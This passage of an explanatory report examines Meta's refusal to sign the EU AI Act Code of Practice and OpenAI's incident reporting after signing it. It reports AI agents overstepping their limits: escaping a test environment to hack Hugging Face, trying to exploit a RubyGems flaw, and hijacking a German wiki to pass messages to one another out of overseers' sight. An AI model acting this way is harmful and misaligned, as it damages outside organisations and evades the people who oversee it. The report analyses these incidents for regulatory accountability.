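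Engadget suggested that Meta may also have thought it could win a fight with the EU because it had an ally in the White House. President Trump had pressed the EU in April 2025 to abandon the Act. This is a journalist's inference, and Kaplan's statement does not mention the US government. Meta was later slow to accept outside review in the US too, and in June 2026 it was the only major American developer not taking part in voluntary federal reviews of new models (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Meta said it hoped to join soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Its reluctance to sign the Code may therefore have had less to do with Europe than Kaplan's wording implies.

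The two companies also distributed their models differently. In 2025 Meta was best known for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone could download. OpenAI mainly ran its models on its own servers. A developer that has released its weights cannot easily monitor how people use them or stop people from removing safeguards, so it probably finds the duties on outputs and on risks after release harder to meet. The copyright chapter makes one allowance for this by letting providers of open-source models warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, rather than ban those uses in their terms. But openness cannot fully explain Meta's refusal, because Mistral also releases open weights and was the first to commit.

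Copyright is even less of a difference between the two companies, since authors in the United States had sued both over books used in training. Disliking the copyright chapter would also not explain why Meta rejected the safety chapter, which xAI signed without signing the others.

Signing was probably easier for companies that already had suitable safety documents. OpenAI listed its own in the July post, and Anthropic explicitly connected its existing documents to signing. But Meta also had a document to build on, the Frontier AI Framework, which it published in February 2025 as its policy on severe risks from advanced models. Meta may have had more to add than OpenAI, particularly on outside evaluation.

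Their business interests in Europe differed more. OpenAI sells subscriptions and access to its models, and it wanted European governments as partners. Its July post tied signing to its European campaign, which is direct evidence that these interests mattered. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and its revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). It seems plausible that Meta had less to gain from the AI Office's goodwill, but this is an inference from its business model, and Meta has not given it as a reason.

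### What has refusing cost Meta?

Meta had still not signed the code by 30 July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Meta did sign a different EU code that week, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. That code covers Article 50 of the Act, on marking and labelling what AI systems produce, but not documentation, training data or systemic risk. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta's head of European public policy said that signing reflected work the company had been doing since February 2024. He also warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Google had likewise signed a code a year earlier while criticising the rules around it. Meta's decision to sign makes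 it unlikely that the company objects to voluntary EU codes on principle.

It is much less clear how Meta complies with its duties for general-purpose models. Kaplan did not describe an alternative to the Code in his statement. Meta's older models have until August 2027 to comply, but its newer ones get no such delay.

There is no public sign yet of the extra scrutiny that Regnier mentioned. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on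 the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. It added that the copyright questions were aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training content. Meta could be one of the recipients, but there is no public evidence that it is, and its refusal to sign the Code does not mean that it stayed out of the talks.

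The AI Office may have had more pressing work than pursuing a missing signature. The companies that have attracted the most attention are signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Soares reported that 34 people worked in the office's compliance team and 38 in its safety team.

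Meta does have serious trouble with the Commission under other laws. Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots during an investigation. In July the Commission preliminarily found that the design of Instagram and Facebook was addictive, in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 3 December it issued another preliminary finding, over scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover. Neither finding is evidence of a penalty for rejecting the Code. The scam case belongs to proceedings that the Commission opened in April 2024, more than a year before Kaplan's post, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

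## Has OpenAI kept to the Code since signing it?

OpenAI has published documents that match much of the Code's safety chapter, but only the AI Office receives the detailed evidence of how the company applies them. Outsiders can learn more from its mixed record of reporting several incidents in 2026 in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used or attacked other organisations' systems. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI about the incidents but had not found it in breach of the AI Act.

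### What the safety chapter requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) divides its safety and security chapter into ten commitments. The first is to write a Safety and Security Framework, the company's general policy for assessing and reducing large-scale risks. The company must sort risks into tiers, mainly by what its models can do, and explain which safeguards each tier needs. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Its list of risks must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

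The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and leave a safety margin. If a model does not meet the criteria, the company has to reduce the risk before it goes on developing, releasing or using the model.

For each covered model, the company also writes a Model Report, which it should normally send to the AI Office by the day of release. The report explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and gives the results of the safety tests. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can interpret the results itself. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must also update the report if an incident or a near miss undermines the report's reasoning.

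The security commitment requires a company to state which attackers it is protecting its models against. These must include outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models themselves, such as one that copies its own weights out of storage. These rules mainly address theft and unauthorised access, so they fit less well when a model attacks somebody else's computers.

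The Code still requires outside evaluation after a model is released. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The last major duty is to report serious incidents. The Act requires this "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

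| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model led to the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

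### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI describes its own compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The account relies mainly on two documents. The Preparedness Framework covers much of the same material as the framework the Code requires, but OpenAI adopted it in 2023, long before signing, and updated it in 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework builds on it and explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including the Code. OpenAI did not mention this second framework when it listed its safety work in July 2025, so it is probably the clearest addition since the pledge.

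OpenAI also points to its system cards, which probably cover much of what the Code requires signatories to publish. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive material. However, a system card cannot replace the full Model Report, and readers cannot tell how much the full report adds.

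OpenAI's account has some gaps. It describes the Code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security", which leaves out the copyright chapter OpenAI also signed. It doesn't mention the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has published one for its newer models. OpenAI also uses cybersecurity as its main example of how its governance adapts, without mentioning the breach by its own models that it had disclosed ten days before the post. The post shows which procedures OpenAI has but very little about how well they worked, though a policy post doesn't have to cover every failure.

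There does not appear to be a public assessment that scores OpenAI's conduct against the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects relevant passages from leading AI companies' public documents for each safety measure. It shows what companies had already promised or did voluntarily, but it used the Code's third draft and appeared on the day of OpenAI's pledge, so it cannot show whether OpenAI kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) cites the Code's incident rules as a point of reference, but it dates from November 2025, before the incidents described below.

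It would be difficult for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI has kept to the Code. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, the Model Reports and the incident reports, but EU law requires it to keep them confidential. It can also request a model's detailed architecture and records of the company's main safety decisions. The public record would look much the same whether OpenAI was carrying out its duties fully or badly.

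### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the company called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation.

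*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* both confirm that OpenAI notified the EU. The date of the notification does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported on time. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest, so if the Code covered the incident, the first report was due by 26 July, or earlier if the company had known before it went public.

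It is less obvious that the breach was a serious incident under the Act itself. According to Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting*, the Act's definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly cause:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

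This list does not include cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face breach would have to count as something else, such as serious harm to property, or a breach of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. The Code is clearer because it names cyberattacks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act.

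Even if OpenAI reported the incident promptly, it may not have managed the risk properly beforehand. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that safety experts who looked into the case found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. If this second-hand account is right, the episode may be a bigger problem for OpenAI than a late report, because the Code expects companies to keep assessing a model's risks during development and to act on what they find.

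The EU may never publish a full explanation. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited, and GovAI says they left important questions unanswered.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI handled a second case differently. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had in May targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

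A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv's headline says OpenAI failed to report the incident "in accordance with" EU rules. That goes further than the evidence, since Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

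Whether OpenAI had to report depends on what the agents achieved. If they broke into the registry, or OpenAI thought it reasonably likely that they had, the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would apply from the day it became aware. If they tried and failed, the case looks more like what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses do not need a separate report, but a company may have to review its framework and update its Model Report after one. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI did either. If OpenAI's version of events is right, there was probably nothing to report under the Act's definition.

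The five-day reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider with poor monitoring may learn of an incident late and still report on time. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to look actively for incidents, including in media reports, research papers and social media. In the RubyGems case, outsiders made the incident public four months after it happened.

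Outsiders also discovered a third incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, relaying Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A named official's confirmation is better evidence, but Euractiv's article is more recent, and the contradiction remains unexplained. Euractiv inferred from the unreported cases that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.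 That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, since nobody has shown that it caused any measurable harm.

Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and, as PYMNTS also noted, should explain in detail how the company plans to address the problem. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour, in which models took actions nobody intended, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The disclosures and framework improve on its earlier practice, but they came after outsiders had exposed two of the incidents.

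### Does the Act cover models in testing?

OpenAI may have a more basic defence for the Hugging Face breach. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it never released.

Huxiu's commentary bases the legal case for this defence on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents begin only at release. If so, an unreleased model could cause serious damage without triggering any of them.

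The main counterargument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face, and the drafters were probably thinking of deliberate trials when they excluded real-world testing. But a model attacking another company's live systems is hard to describe as a contained test. MLex reports that it is unclear how the provision applies in such a case.

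The Commission may not have to rely on that exception. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this reading. Under its preamble, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Code also treats different versions of a model as one model when assessing risk, so it might cover an unreleased version of a product already on sale but not an entirely separate research model.

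However, the Code cannot fill a gap in the Act. It says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording, and signing it adds no legal duties. If the Act exempts what happened during the test, OpenAI may have broken a promise, but the Commission could not fine it for that.

Legal opinion remains divided. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that does not settle the question, because a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts have raised the possibility of updating the Act to cover risks from models still in testing.

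California has the same problem as Europe. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI.

### What the Commission has done

The AI Office has tried cooperation as well as formal powers. Shortly before those powers began, the Tech Policy Press article *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* reported that a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, had begun meeting to help companies comply.

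The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler reported the date as 24 August, while Huxiu's summary gives 29 August. The AI Office most likely sent them on 24 August, since Huxiu's main text says that Virkkunen confirmed them on the 29th. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the requests went to more than thirty companies, so receiving one does not indicate that a company is under suspicion.

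The autumn requests were more pointed. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. One was the Hugging Face breach, and in the other an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office requested information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Euronews called this an investigation, but legally the Commission had only demanded information.

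The matter was still open in November. On the 16th, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. Later that month, Uuk reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

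A formal investigation would mean that the Commission suspected a breach of the Act. OpenAI could still contest the facts or invoke the research exemption. The Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover over the incidents, but only after finding a breach. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web, so OpenAI's replies to the requests also carry a legal risk.
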